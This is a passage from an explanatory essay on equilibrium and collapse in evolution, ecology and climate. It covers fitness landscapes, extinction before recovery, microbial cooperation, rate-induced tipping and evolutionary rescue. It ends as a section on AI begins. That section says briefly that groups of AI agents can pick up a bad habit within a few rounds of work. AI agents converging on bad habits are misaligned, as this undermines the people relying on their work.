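The time to reach equilibrium also depends on how players search. Jaleel and Shamma (2018), in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, compared two learning rules that lead to the same long-run behaviour. Under the first, a player works out the payoff of every available action and usually picks the best, while under the second, a player compares the current action with one random alternative. The first rule uses more information, but it doesn't always find the best joint outcome sooner. When the same group of states traps players under both rules, those using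 the second rule face a lower barrier to leaving.

### Peaks that are out of reach

A population can take an impractically long time to reach a fitness peak even if every step is an improvement. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each combination of genes has a height and neighbouring combinations differ by one mutation. They had usually assumed that natural selection would reach a nearby peak fairly quickly if nothing else interfered. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) showed that on some landscapes the number of uphill steps grows so fast with the number of genes that no real population could reach a peak.

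A small example shows how a climb can become so long. Take three genes with two versions each, 0 and 1, and let fitness rise in this order:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

Each combination differs from the next by one mutation, and the only peak is 100. A population starting at 000 could reach it in one mutation. But if it always takes the smallest available improvement, it takes seven steps and passes through all eight combinations. With 20 genes in the same pattern, the peak is still one mutation away, but the long route takes more than a million steps.

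Populations don't generally choose the smallest improvement, so this path is artificial. Kaznatcheev's result is stronger. On some landscapes with a single peak, a population takes exponentially many steps even if it always adopts the best available mutation, and on others it takes that long if it adopts beneficial mutations at random. On the hardest landscapes with many peaks, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly. This last result depends on an unproved assumption in computer science that no fast general method exists for finding such peaks.

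These are worst cases, and Kaznatcheev left open how common they are in nature. On a hard landscape, the advantage of the available mutations can't shrink exponentially fast, so a population can keep improving for a very long time even though a peak exists. This fits the bacteria in Lenski's experiment, whose fitness has kept rising ever more slowly without levelling off.

Kaznatcheev suggested that hard fitness landscapes might help to maintain cooperation. Cooperators can spread along with useful mutations that arise among them, even if cooperating lowers their fitness, but only while there are useful mutations left to find. Such a population would keep cooperating because it had not reached equilibrium, and might stop if it ever did.

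### When selection is as fast as interaction

Faster selection can lead a population to a different equilibrium instead of bringing it to the same one sooner. The replicator equation uses average payoffs, which assumes that every player meets a representative sample of the population before selection acts. In *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) examined other relative speeds of interaction and selection. They report that types that would be less fit under the replicator equation can survive and even come to dominate.

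The extreme case is a population in which selection follows every single encounter. Two players meet at random, and one of them reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff. The offspring replaces a random member of the population. When two players of the same type meet, the offspring's type is certain, however high or low their payoffs are. Payoffs affect the result only when a cooperator meets a defector. If the cooperator then gets *S* and the defector gets *T*, the expected change in the share *x* of cooperators is proportional to

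x(1 − x)(S − T)/(S + T)

A defector gets more than the cooperator it meets, so the share of cooperators falls in every mixed population. In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes for stag alone gets 0 and the partner who deserts gets 3, so the share hunting stag falls even if it starts at 99 per cent. The payoff for catching a stag together no longer matters, and stag hunting no longer has a basin of attraction.

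Defectors can take over even in a game with no temptation to defect. Suppose two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 3. Cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does, and cooperators take over under the replicator equation. But the defector in each mixed pair still does better than its partner, so if selection follows every encounter, defectors take over instead.

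The same thing happens to the 50 players who chose between Trigger and always defecting. When the two strategies meet, the Trigger player expects 2.5 points and the defector 5.5, so the defector reproduces 69 per cent of the time. The 7 points that Trigger players earn from meeting each other gave them the advantage above a 40 per cent share, but those points no longer help. As players have more encounters between rounds of selection, payoffs average out and the threshold returns.

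If encounters and selection both ran a thousand times faster, the population would reach the same equilibrium in a thousandth of the time. But if only selection sped up, so much that players copied or replaced each other after a single encounter, a population on its way to cooperation could end in defection.

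## When does a group die out before it can share in the equilibrium?

A group misses the equilibrium if its numbers reach zero, or fall too low to recover, before conditions turn in its favour. A group that dies out cannot return, but in smooth models such as the replicator equation, a shrinking group never quite reaches zero. A forecast of where the survivors end up can therefore be right even when a small or fast-shrinking group has almost no chance of being among them.

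### From a million to 45, or to none

Suppose a group of one million shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time until conditions improve, and then grows at the same rate. While it shrinks, a smooth model gives its size as

N(t) = 1,000,000 × e^(−0.5t)

About 45 members remain if the bad period lasts 20 units, and about 0.002 if it lasts 40. In the model, the group recovers to a million in both cases, after another 20 or 40 units respectively. A real group of 45 may also recover, but no group can have 0.002 members, so a real group has almost certainly died out after 40 units.

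Fowler (2021), in *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae*, gives a formula for the odds when members give birth and die at random. If a shrinking group starts with *m* members, and each has on average *b* births and *d* deaths per unit of time, the probability that the group has died out by time *t* is

[d(1 − e^(−(d−b)t)) / (d − b·e^(−(d−b)t))]^m

With *b* at 0.5 and *d* at 1, the group is almost certain to be alive after 20 time units. Its chance of survival is about 50 per cent after 27 units and 0.1 per cent after 40. The chance falls quickly, from 90 per cent at time 24.6 to 10 per cent at time 30.7. Starting with ten times as many members would delay this decline by only 4.6 units.

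If the two rates then swap, each survivor's line of descendants has an even chance of dying out. The chance that all 45 lines die out is about three in 100 trillion, compared with one in two for a single survivor's line.

Some groups need far more than 45 members to recover, because individuals can't find mates or defend themselves when there are too few of them. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a group below a threshold size shrinks even in good conditions. If the threshold were 500, the group in the example would fall below it after 15.2 units of time, so it would probably die out after a bad period of 20 units, even if 45 members were still alive at the end of it. Hou, Yan and Zhou (2026) proved in *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes* that a large population starting exactly at such a threshold is about equally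 likely to die out early or to reach its stable size. The range of starting sizes for which the outcome depends on chance grows with the square root of the population's scale, so for a population 100 times larger, the range is ten times wider in numbers but ten times narrower as a share of the population.

### The atto-fox

In 1986, James Murray and colleagues published a model of rabies spreading through foxes, in which later waves of infection followed the first. Denis Mollison, a statistician, pointed out in 1991 that after the first wave, the density of infected foxes where the epidemic had begun fell to about one atto-fox, or 10⁻¹⁸ of a fox, per square kilometre. At that density, all the land on Earth would hold less than a billionth of one infected fox. In the model, this remnant still started the second wave once healthy foxes had become numerous again.

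In *Effect of population size in a Prey-Predator model*, Campillo and Lobry (2011) quote Mollison's criticism and show that smooth equations can mislead even when the population is in the millions. Their smooth equations for predators and prey predict the same regular cycles at any population size. They added random births and deaths and ran the model 1,000 times at each size, for up to 1,000 units of time.

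| Typical number of prey | Runs that ended in extinction |
|---|---|
| 4 million | 100% |
| 10 million | 87% |
| 15 million | 26% |
| 20 million | 0% |

The regular cycle in this model runs close to a boundary. If chance pushes the populations across it, the prey fall to far lower numbers than the cycle ever reaches. A smaller population has larger random swings and a narrower margin of safety, which is why the odds of extinction change so abruptly. Campillo and Lobry concede that the effect occurs only if the predators' death rate lies in a narrow range, but a death rate that varies with the seasons can pass through that range repeatedly.

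Rabies does return, so the prediction of later waves may have been right even though the mechanism was impossible. Fowler suggests that what is missing is a reservoir where the virus can persist while it is rare among foxes. In experiments from the 1960s, most infected foxes fell ill after about a month, but around 10 per cent survived for up to six months. Other mammals also carry rabies. Before vaccination, British towns too small to sustain measles kept catching it from London. *Migrations in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model and the "atto-fox" problem* gives conditions under which movement between two habitats stops the prey in a predator-prey model from becoming too scarce.

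Without a reservoir, modellers have to correct the equations themselves. *When vector abundance constrains vector-borne transmission* (2026) does this for a mosquito-borne disease. When the model contains less than one infectious host in the whole area, the correction makes transmission fall faster than the number of infectious hosts, so that a fraction of a host can't start the next season's outbreak.

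### Populations that have not died out yet

In many models with random births and deaths, an isolated population is certain to die out eventually, but this may take a very long time. To describe the period before extinction, ecologists study how population sizes are distributed among the populations that still exist. If this distribution stays the same over time, it is called quasi-stationary. For example, 1,000 islands might have similar rabbit colonies. Every year a few colonies die out, while the rest keep fluctuating around the same size. The quasi-stationary distribution gives the share of surviving colonies at each size.

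*Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) shows that once a population has settled into this pattern, its risk of extinction per unit of time is constant, so a population that has been in it for a century is no safer than one that has just entered it. The risk falls steeply as the typical population size increases. In a standard model with a typical population of *K*, the average time to extinction is roughly e^K/K by Fowler's approximation, measured in units of the average time between births to an individual. That is about 2,200 units if *K* is 10, and about 24 million if *K* is 20.

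A quasi-stationary distribution describes only the populations that survive, which may be few. Méléard and Villemonais distinguish populations that settle into this distribution long before they are likely to die out from those that settle so slowly that nearly all die out first. For populations with an Allee threshold, Hou and colleagues describe the state after the early phase as a mixture of two outcomes, settling around a stable size and extinction. The first is weighted by the probability that a population reaches that size before dying out.

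Suppose each population has a 5 per cent chance of surviving to reach its stable size. An ecologist who arrived later would find every existing population near its stable size, although about 95 per cent of those that started had disappeared. Millidge's examples of cooperation in biology are also survivors, so they show that competition can lead to cooperation but not how many groups died out on the way.

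### When selection destroys a population

So far the bad conditions have come from outside, but selection can also create them. Most of the games described earlier keep the number of players fixed. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, for example, there were still 100 players after cooperation had collapsed. If a population's size depends on how well its members do, the same process can kill everyone. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a viable population evolves in a way that drives it extinct.

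Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, illustrate it with consumers who harvest a living resource. The resource has an Allee effect, so it can't recover once it becomes too scarce. A rare newcomer that harvests with intensity *s* multiplies at the rate

r = esN − m − kC

Here *N* is the amount of resource, *C* is the number of consumers already present, and *e* is how efficiently they turn food into offspring. Consumers die at a basic rate *m*, and *k* measures how much crowding adds to that. Whatever *N* and *C* are, a newcomer that harvests harder grows faster, so harvesting gradually intensifies and leaves less of the resource for everybody. The healthy equilibrium and the tipping point below it move closer together until they meet and vanish, and then the resource and its consumers suddenly collapse and die out.

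Many biologists had thought that selection could drive a population extinct only if individual and common interests conflicted and selection maximised nothing. Parvinen and Dieckmann found a counterexample by setting *k* to zero, so that selection does maximise a measure of fitness. As the consumers evolve to harvest more intensively, their numbers and the amount of resource begin to swing. The swings widen until they reach the boundary between survival and extinction, by which time the consumers are better harvesters than any of their ancestors.

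*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* models soil microbes that release enzymes to break down food for themselves and their neighbours. In a large, isolated population, selection always favours microbes that make less enzyme, until the population has too little food to survive.

There is little evidence from outside models. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, evolutionary suicide occurs in many kinds of ecological model, but few researchers have looked for it in real populations. One exception is a 2003 experiment by Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells survive starvation by cooperating to form spores. Some cheating strains spread among the cooperators and then drove the whole population extinct. Alvaro Sanchez and Jeff Gore found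 that yeast populations with many cheaters are also less likely to survive a sudden shock. Real populations may have protections that simple models lack. *A Stochastic Adaptive Dynamics Model for Bacterial Populations* (2021) reports no evolutionary suicide in simulations of bacteria that could become dormant, and conjectures that dormancy prevents it.

### Rabbits and myxomatosis

Myxomatosis in Australia is one of the best-documented cases of a deadly disease becoming less deadly. The myxoma virus causes only a small skin tumour in its natural hosts, South American rabbits, but the original strain released in Australia killed about 99.8 per cent of the European rabbits it infected. Australian scientists released it in 1950 to control an estimated 600 million European rabbits, and mosquitoes carried it across the south-east of the country. Within about two years, by the usual estimate, only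 100 million were left.

Even if that strain had infected every rabbit in Australia, about 1.2 million would have survived, but a colony of 300 would have had a 55 per cent chance of dying out. The species survived because it was numerous, widespread and quick to breed, and because many rabbits escaped infection.

The virus soon changed. Frank Fenner and his colleagues tested samples from the wild on laboratory rabbits, which had no inherited resistance, and sorted the strains into five grades. By the mid-1950s the most common strains were in the middle grade, which killed 70 to 95 per cent of infected rabbits. The original strain usually killed a rabbit in less than two weeks, so mosquitoes had little time to pick up the virus from its skin. Rabbits with a middle-grade strain stayed infectious longer. The mildest strains spread less well because rabbits carried less virus in their skin and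 recovered sooner.

The rabbits changed too. Fenner's group caught young rabbits at Lake Urana in New South Wales after successive epidemics and infected them with the same test strain. Over seven epidemics, the death rate fell from about 90 per cent to about 25 per cent. In 2019 Joel Alves and colleagues compared modern rabbits with museum specimens from before the virus arrived. Rabbits in Australia, Britain and France had become resistant largely through the same gene variants, which existed before the epidemics. The species therefore didn't have to wait for new mutations, but a small colony might have had none of these variants.

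By 1991 Australia again had an estimated 200 to 300 million rabbits. Rabbits and the virus now coexisted, and the disease was much less deadly than when it first arrived, but most of the rabbits alive at its arrival had died before this happened.

The virus stopped becoming milder. As rabbits grew more resistant, strains that they could quickly fight off became less common. Peter Kerr and colleagues reported in 2017 that some viruses collected in the 1990s were extremely lethal to laboratory rabbits. These strains suppressed the immune system, and many of the rabbits died of something like septic shock, often with few of the usual skin swellings.

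Selection favours strains that infect more new hosts, so diseases do not generally evolve to be mild. Sparing its host helps a strain only if that lets it spread further. Suppose one strain infects one rabbit a day for 10 days, a second infects one every two days for 30 days, and a third infects one every ten days for 60 days. They cause 10, 15 and 6 new infections, so selection favours the second strain even if the third does hardly any harm. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus has spread in Australia since 1995. Flies can carry it from carcasses, so a rabbit's death doesn't end transmission. In 2014 Peter Elsworth and colleagues reported that this virus had become more virulent as wild rabbits became resistant.

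### Chestnut blight

The American chestnut has had no comparable recovery. Foresters first noticed chestnut blight, a disease caused by an Asian fungus, in New York in 1904. By about 1950 it had killed most of the mature trees across the species' range, perhaps four billion. Asian chestnuts, which had evolved alongside the fungus, can usually live with it. Chestnuts could therefore coexist with the fungus, but the American species had not had time to evolve the same resistance.

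The chestnut blight fungus kills the trunk but usually leaves the roots alive. The roots keep sending up shoots, but most of these catch the blight and die back before they can produce many seeds, so selection has few chances to spread resistance. The fungus can also live on oaks and dead wood, so it doesn't die out when chestnuts become scarce. In parts of Europe, a virus that weakens the fungus has helped chestnuts recover, but the virus has spread poorly in North America.

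Hundreds of millions of American chestnut stems survive, nearly all of them small. The species has not entered the absorbing state of extinction, but it has almost disappeared from the forest canopy. It has not evolved resistance to blight on its own, so breeders and genetic engineers have been trying to add it.

### A crash that rescued cooperation

A collapse can also help cooperation recover. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered two strains of *E. coli*. One strain, the cooperators, released a molecule that switched on tolerance to the antibiotic gentamicin in nearby cells. The other strain, the cheaters, responded to the molecule but didn't make it. When a population had too many cheaters, too little of the molecule accumulated, and the antibiotic killed most of the cells.

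The team began with about 10,000 cells in each well of a laboratory plate, 20 per cent of them cooperators. With so many cells, every well had nearly the same mix. The antibiotic reduced the populations, more so at the higher dose, but hardly changed the share of cooperators.

For the second round, the team spread cells over new wells at the density and share of cooperators that the crash had left. After the more severe crash, each well received very few cells, if any. If 20 per cent of all cells are cooperators, a well with one cell has a 20 per cent chance of containing only cooperators. With two cells the chance is 4 per cent, and with ten it is about one in ten million. Cooperators in wells without cheaters produced enough of the molecule to survive the next dose much better than cheaters on their own. When the team combined the wells, the population had typically grown and contained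 a larger share of cooperators. In the accompanying computer model, cheaters then spread again and the cycle repeated.

The recovery depended on several features of the experiment. The cells needed the shared molecule to survive, so cheaters couldn't prosper alone. The crash left few enough cells for chance to separate cooperators from cheaters, but it didn't kill them all. The population also split into small groups and later came back together, though the researchers did the splitting and mixing themselves. They followed some plates through the whole second round and inferred the outcome for the rest from wells that contained only cooperators or only cheaters. Mutations could also interfere, because a cheater that became resistant to gentamicin no longer needed the molecule. This was less of a problem after a severe crash, because fewer cells were left to mutate.

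Cooperation can also recover by chance, without this regrouping. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (Nowak and colleagues, 2017) studies a model in which defectors have the advantage in every mixed population and the whole population can die out. Sometimes the defectors die out by chance, and the remaining cooperators can survive on their own. In both studies, cooperation recovers only if some cooperators live through the bad period. In the *E. coli* experiment, the first dose of antibiotic killed most of the cooperators along with the cheaters, and the later recovery came from the descendants of the few cooperators that survived.

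## Does faster change make collapse more likely?

Faster change makes collapse more likely when a population has to keep up with new conditions, but less likely when it only has to get through a dangerous period. In one experiment, most yeast populations died out when their surroundings worsened overnight, but all survived when the same change came in two steps. In some climate models, by contrast, a system can pass a tipping point and recover if conditions improve soon enough.

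### Yeast that share sugar

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, grew baker's yeast on sucrose, which the cells must break down before they can grow quickly on it. Cooperators make an enzyme that breaks down the sucrose just outside the cell. They keep about 1 per cent of the resulting simpler sugars, and the rest drifts away to other cells. The cheaters lacked the gene for the enzyme, so they avoided the burden of making it.

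Every day, the researchers moved one part in 667 of each culture into fresh food, so a population had to double about 9.4 times a day to maintain its numbers. Its growth depended on how many cooperators it had. In a dense culture with plenty of cooperators, there was enough sugar for everyone, and cheaters grew fastest. In a sparse culture, most of the sugar was too diluted to use and everyone grew slowly, but cooperators had the advantage because they kept 1 per cent of the sugar for themselves.

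The size of the population and its mix of strains therefore affect each other. Allen and Nowak's (2013) commentary, *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, describes the resulting cycle. As cheaters spread, sugar runs short and the population shrinks. This favours cooperators, whose sugar lets the population grow until cheaters have the advantage again. Density also matters in another yeast, which Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026) studied in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*. Their experiment favoured cells that sank quickly, which cheaters did by clinging to clusters of cooperators. In thinner cultures the cheaters met fewer clusters, and their share of the population fell faster.

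Sanchez and Gore started 60 cultures with different densities and different shares of cooperators, and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. When they plotted density against the share of cooperators, a boundary called a separatrix divided the cultures that survived from those that died out. The survivors spiralled in towards an equilibrium of about 57,800 cells per microlitre, of which 8.6 per cent were cooperators.

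Cooperators became more common in the dying cultures because they were outgrowing the cheaters, but there were too few of them to make enough sugar before the next dilution. A rising share of cooperators is therefore a poor sign of safety unless one also knows how the total population is changing.

The size of a healthy population can be just as misleading. Populations of cooperators alone settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre, only 3 per cent more than mixed populations. But when the researchers diluted both kinds by a factor of 32,000 for one day, all six pure populations recovered and all six mixed ones died out. After that dilution, a pure population would have started the day with about 370 cooperators and a mixed one with about 30. In tests at ten dilution strengths, pure populations could withstand a dilution about five times as severe as mixed ones could.

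### Overnight or in two steps

Sanchez and Gore then made conditions permanently worse by raising the daily dilution from 667 to 1,739, so a population had to double 10.8 times a day to maintain its size. Some cultures faced the whole increase at once, while others spent ten days at 1,333 first.

| Change in daily dilution | Mixed populations that survived | Pure cooperators that survived |
|---|---|---|
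| From 667 to 1,739 at once | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| From 667 to 1,333, then to 1,739 ten days later | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Mixed populations could live at the higher dilution, since all six did so after the two-step change. In the researchers' model, harsher conditions move both the equilibrium and the separatrix, the boundary between the basins of survival and extinction. The sudden change put a population that had been in equilibrium into the basin of extinction. The smaller change to 1,333 left it in the basin of survival, so it moved to a new equilibrium, from which it could survive the next step. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a gradual increase, every population survived.

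Each group had only six populations. If the speed of the change had made no difference, a gap as large as one survivor against six would still have arisen about 1.5 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The effect is probably real, particularly as the model had predicted it, but its size is uncertain. The team varied only the dilution, though they expected changes in temperature or sugar to have similar effects.

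### Falling behind a moving equilibrium

Collapse of this kind is called rate-induced tipping: conditions change too fast for a system to follow, although each set of conditions has a safe equilibrium. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish it from collapse because the equilibrium disappears, and from collapse because of random disturbances. Their simplest example is

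dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here *x* is the state of the system, λ stands for outside conditions, and μ is a positive constant. While λ stays fixed, the system has a stable equilibrium at x = −λ − √μ and a tipping point at x = −λ + √μ. If *x* starts below the tipping point, it approaches the equilibrium, and if it starts above, it grows without limit.

Now let λ rise at a steady rate *r*. The equilibrium and the tipping point both move downwards at that rate, and the distance between them stays the same. To see whether the system can keep up, measure its position relative to the moving conditions by writing y = x + λ. Since *y* changes at the rate of *x* plus the rate of λ,

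dy/dt = y² − μ + r

The system can follow the moving equilibrium if *y* can settle at a fixed value, which requires y² = μ − r. If *r* is less than μ, *y* settles at −√(μ − r), and the system follows some distance behind the equilibrium. If *r* is greater than μ, *y*'s rate of change is always positive, so *y* rises for ever and the system runs away. In the original equation, the squared term can't be negative, so *x* can't fall faster than μ and can't keep up with an equilibrium that does.

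If μ is 1, the system trails its equilibrium by 0.29 at a rate of 0.5 and by 0.68 at a rate of 0.9. At a rate of 1.1, a system that starts in equilibrium runs away after about 9 units of time. At 1.01 it runs away after about 30, and for most of that time it seems to be keeping up, like the ocean model that lingered after its equilibrium had vanished.

The change must also go far enough. Solving the equation for a change that proceeds at a constant rate and then stops gives these limits, again with μ at 1:

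| Total rise in λ | Slowest rate that causes collapse |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | None |
| 3 | About 2.16 |
| 10 | About 1.08 |
| No limit | Anything above 1 |

A rise of less than 2, the distance between the equilibrium and the tipping point, can't cause collapse at any speed. A larger rise causes collapse if it exceeds a critical speed, which is lower the further the rise goes. The critical speed is also lower if a disturbance has already pushed the system towards the tipping point. By Ashwin and colleagues' formula, the critical speed for an unending rise is 1 for a system that starts at equilibrium, but 0.75 for one that starts three-quarters of the way from there to the tipping point.

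They also found a critical speed in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. They shifted the model's reflectivity settings smoothly from one safe combination to another. When the constant controlling the speed of the shift was 0.18 per year, the temperature was disturbed but returned to equilibrium, whereas at 0.19 it ran away.

In another of their examples, the system has only one equilibrium and would return to it from any starting point if conditions stopped changing. Fast change can still push it far from that equilibrium, so a proof that the system always recovers would not rule out a dangerous excursion. Peat soil may behave like this, because if it warms too quickly, heat from its own decomposition can warm it further.

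Rate-induced tipping may also give little warning. A common sign of an approaching tipping point is slower recovery from small disturbances, which happens as an equilibrium loses stability. But in rate-induced tipping, the equilibrium may remain just as stable. Ashwin and colleagues think the usual signs might still appear when change is steady, as in the example above, but see no reason to rely on them in general.

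### A race between adaptation and decline

Living populations can evolve to suit new conditions, but they may die out first. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when adaptation saves a population that would otherwise have gone extinct. Gomulkiewicz and Holt set out the standard model in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). In their model, a sudden change in the environment lowers average fitness, the number of surviving offspring per adult, below one. The population shrinks while natural selection raises fitness, and rescue depends on whether fitness gets back above one before too few individuals are left.

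In the version that Barfield and Holt, in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, give, *N* is the size of the population and *d* is how far its average trait is from the best value for the new environment. From one generation to the next, *N* is multiplied by the average fitness *W*, and *d* by a factor *k*:

W = Wmax √(w/(w + P)) exp(−d²/(2(w + P)))

k = (w + (1 − h²)P)/(w + P)

*Wmax* is the fitness of a perfectly adapted individual, *P* is the variance of the trait, and *w* measures how well individuals tolerate a poor fit. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation that offspring can inherit. If *h*² is zero, *k* is 1 and the population never adapts.

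If *P* is 1, *w* is 9, *Wmax* is 1.3 and heritability is 0.5, a jump of four standard deviations in the best value cuts average fitness to 0.55. The distance *d* then shrinks by 5 per cent a generation, and fitness gets back above one after 14 generations. By then, a population of 1,000 has fallen to 36. If heritability were 0.25, recovery would take 27 generations, and the population would fall below two.

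In these equations the population never reaches zero, for the same reason as in the smooth models of the previous section. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore chose a critical size below which they expected extinction. If that size were 100, the population that started at 1,000 would be lost, but one that started at 10,000 would fall to about 360 and recover. Both populations adapt equally fast and would reach the same equilibrium if they survived.

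A shrinking population may also lose the genetic variation it needs to adapt. Barfield and Holt added this effect by making heritability fall with population size. With one set of values, a population of 1,000 recovered and one of 700 died out. In the smaller population, falling numbers slowed evolution, which led to further losses. They call this model a rough guide, because genetic variation doesn't follow population size so closely in nature.

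In their simulations of individual organisms, survival depended heavily on the state of the population when the change arrived. They produced 100 starting populations under the same rules and exposed each to the same sudden change 100 times. Populations survived in 44 per cent of all runs, but one starting population survived in 98 per cent of its runs and another in only 3 per cent. Most extinctions came soon after the change.

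A study of climate change and a flowering plant, *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population*, gives a more realistic example. It assumes that early snowmelt reduces average fitness to 0.88. Without evolution, a population of 200 falls below two plants by the 38th generation. With evolution, the expected number falls to 20 and then recovers, but when the model includes random births and deaths, four out of ten populations still die out.

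*Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* compared populations in which a mutation had appeared with populations that had none, and found that when evolution failed to prevent extinction, it did little to delay it.

### The fastest change a population can follow

When conditions keep changing, a population's average trait trails behind the best value, and the gap eventually becomes steady. In the example above, selection closes 5 per cent of the gap in each generation, so the gap settles at 20 times the distance the best value moves per generation. Average fitness falls below one when the gap exceeds 2.05 standard deviations. The fastest change the population can survive is therefore about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, or half that if heritability is 0.25.

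Above this limit, the population still evolves as fast as its environment changes, but it lags so far behind that it shrinks every generation. Biologists who measured only the trait's rate of change would miss this decline. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) similarly warn that a population can appear to track a changing climate while falling further behind, and then die out abruptly.

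To find realistic limits, Pagel and colleagues simulated almost 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with heritability, mutation and other properties drawn from studies of wild species. Only 5 per cent of the populations kept up for the full 240,000 generations. In a typical survivor, the trait changed by 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. The survivors had unusually high mutation rates, and correcting for that reduced the figure to about 2 per cent, close to the theoretical limit of 2.2 per cent. They conclude that most species can sustain changes of no more than 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation.

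Laboratory populations have changed much faster. Fruit flies under artificial selection added bristles at about 20 per cent of a standard deviation per generation for 75 to 90 generations. But the experimenters restored the flies' numbers after each round, and no one does this for wild populations. The simulations also restored the population to full size every generation, so even their results may be optimistic.

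These limits are per generation. At 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, a change of one standard deviation takes about 33 generations. That is 33 years for an annual plant and about 1,000 years for a species with 30-year generations. Warming that is slow enough for the plant to adapt to can therefore be too fast for the other species.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

In the examples so far, slower change was safer. But faster change can be safer when conditions pass a tipping point and later return. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how far, and for how long, a system can go past the point where its equilibrium disappears and still recover.

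The simplest case is Ashwin and colleagues' equation with λ fixed at zero and −μ replaced by *p*, the distance past the threshold:

dx/dt = x² + p

If *p* is negative, the system has a stable equilibrium and a tipping point. When *p* rises to zero they meet and vanish, and while it is positive *x* can only increase. Suppose *p* rises to a peak *R* at time zero and falls again, following p = R − bt². In the borderline case, the system moves along a straight line, x = ct, from the stable equilibrium before the peak to the tipping point after it. Putting this into the equation gives

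c = R − bt² + c²t²

which holds at all times only if c = R and c² = b. The borderline peak is therefore √b, and the system recovers from any lower one. Conditions are past the threshold for a time T = 2√(R/b), so the system is safe as long as

R × T² < 4

If conditions go four times as far past the threshold, they must return in half the time to avoid collapse. The general law has the same form, with a constant that depends on how quickly the system responds. It is approximate and works best for small, gradual overshoots.

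Ritchie and colleagues applied the law to a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. The monsoon shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight, for example because of air pollution. The model's threshold is a reflected share of about 0.53, compared with 0.47 today. The monsoon can survive about 30 years above the threshold if the share peaks at 0.005 above it, but only about 15 years if the share peaks at 0.02 above it. The model is too simple to guide policy, but these figures fit the law well.

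Random disturbances weaken the guarantee. They can tip a system before conditions reach the threshold, and the longer conditions stay close to it, the more likely this becomes. Approaching a threshold slowly and cautiously can therefore be riskier than reaching it quickly and soon backing away.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, modelled how the Atlantic Ocean's circulation would respond to two temporary rises in global temperature, assuming a threshold of 4°C of warming. When the temperature peaked 1°C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C of warming, the circulation collapsed. When it peaked 2°C above the threshold but settled after 1,150 years, the circulation weakened and then recovered.

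The safe path also depends on what one wants to protect. In the same paper's models, a peak of 3.5°C with a return after 350 years melts the ice cap but spares the Amazon forest, which has a higher threshold. A peak of 5°C with a return after 120 years destroys the forest but not the ice cap. Ice responds slowly enough to survive a short overshoot, whereas the forest can survive only years or decades past its threshold.

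The paper lists three limitations: its models are very simple, the real thresholds are uncertain, and people may not have the technology to cool the planet that fast. Without that technology, the finding that a short overshoot is safe is of little use.

### A fast change and a short stay

Fast change and a short time in danger are easy to confuse because people may call either one a quick transition. According to *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025), rapidly changing conditions can tip a system that has a safe equilibrium throughout, but they can also carry a system past a threshold and back without tipping it. Which effect matters depends on whether the system must adjust to the new conditions or only outlast them.

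Both effects appear in the model of evolutionary rescue. The table uses the earlier values, with heritability at 0.5 and an environment that can support at most 1,000 individuals.

| How the best value of the trait changes | Lowest population |
|---|---|
| Jumps by four standard deviations and stays there | 36 |
| Moves the same distance over 20 generations and stays there | About 540 |
| Jumps by four standard deviations and returns after three generations | About 210 |

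Spreading out the permanent change helps because the population adapts along the way, while ending the temporary change early helps by reducing the number of individuals that die before the old conditions return. So anyone who advises slowing a change, whether in a climate or in AI, has to specify whether that would give people time to adapt or keep them in danger for longer.

Even a brief period of harsh conditions can wipe out a population. The mixed yeast populations faced the 32,000-fold dilution for only one day before normal conditions returned, and all of them died out. But the shock was severe, and a day is a long time for yeast, which normally goes through more than nine generations in that time.

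A change in one system can endanger another, as when a melting ice sheet weakens an ocean current. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the overshoot law to cases where a slow system temporarily pushes a fast one past its threshold. If the push depends on the state of the slow system, slower change in that system is more dangerous because it keeps the fast system past its threshold for longer. If the push depends on how quickly the slow system is changing, as with fresh water from melting ice, slower change also weakens the push, and below a certain speed the fast system never reaches its threshold.

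## How fast is AI changing, and how fast do AI agents and human institutions settle?

The best AI systems improve noticeably within months, while laws and industries usually take years or decades to adjust. Groups of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can pick up a bad habit within a few rounds of work, but experiments reveal much less about whether they would reach lasting cooperation, or how long that would take.

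### How fast is AI improving?

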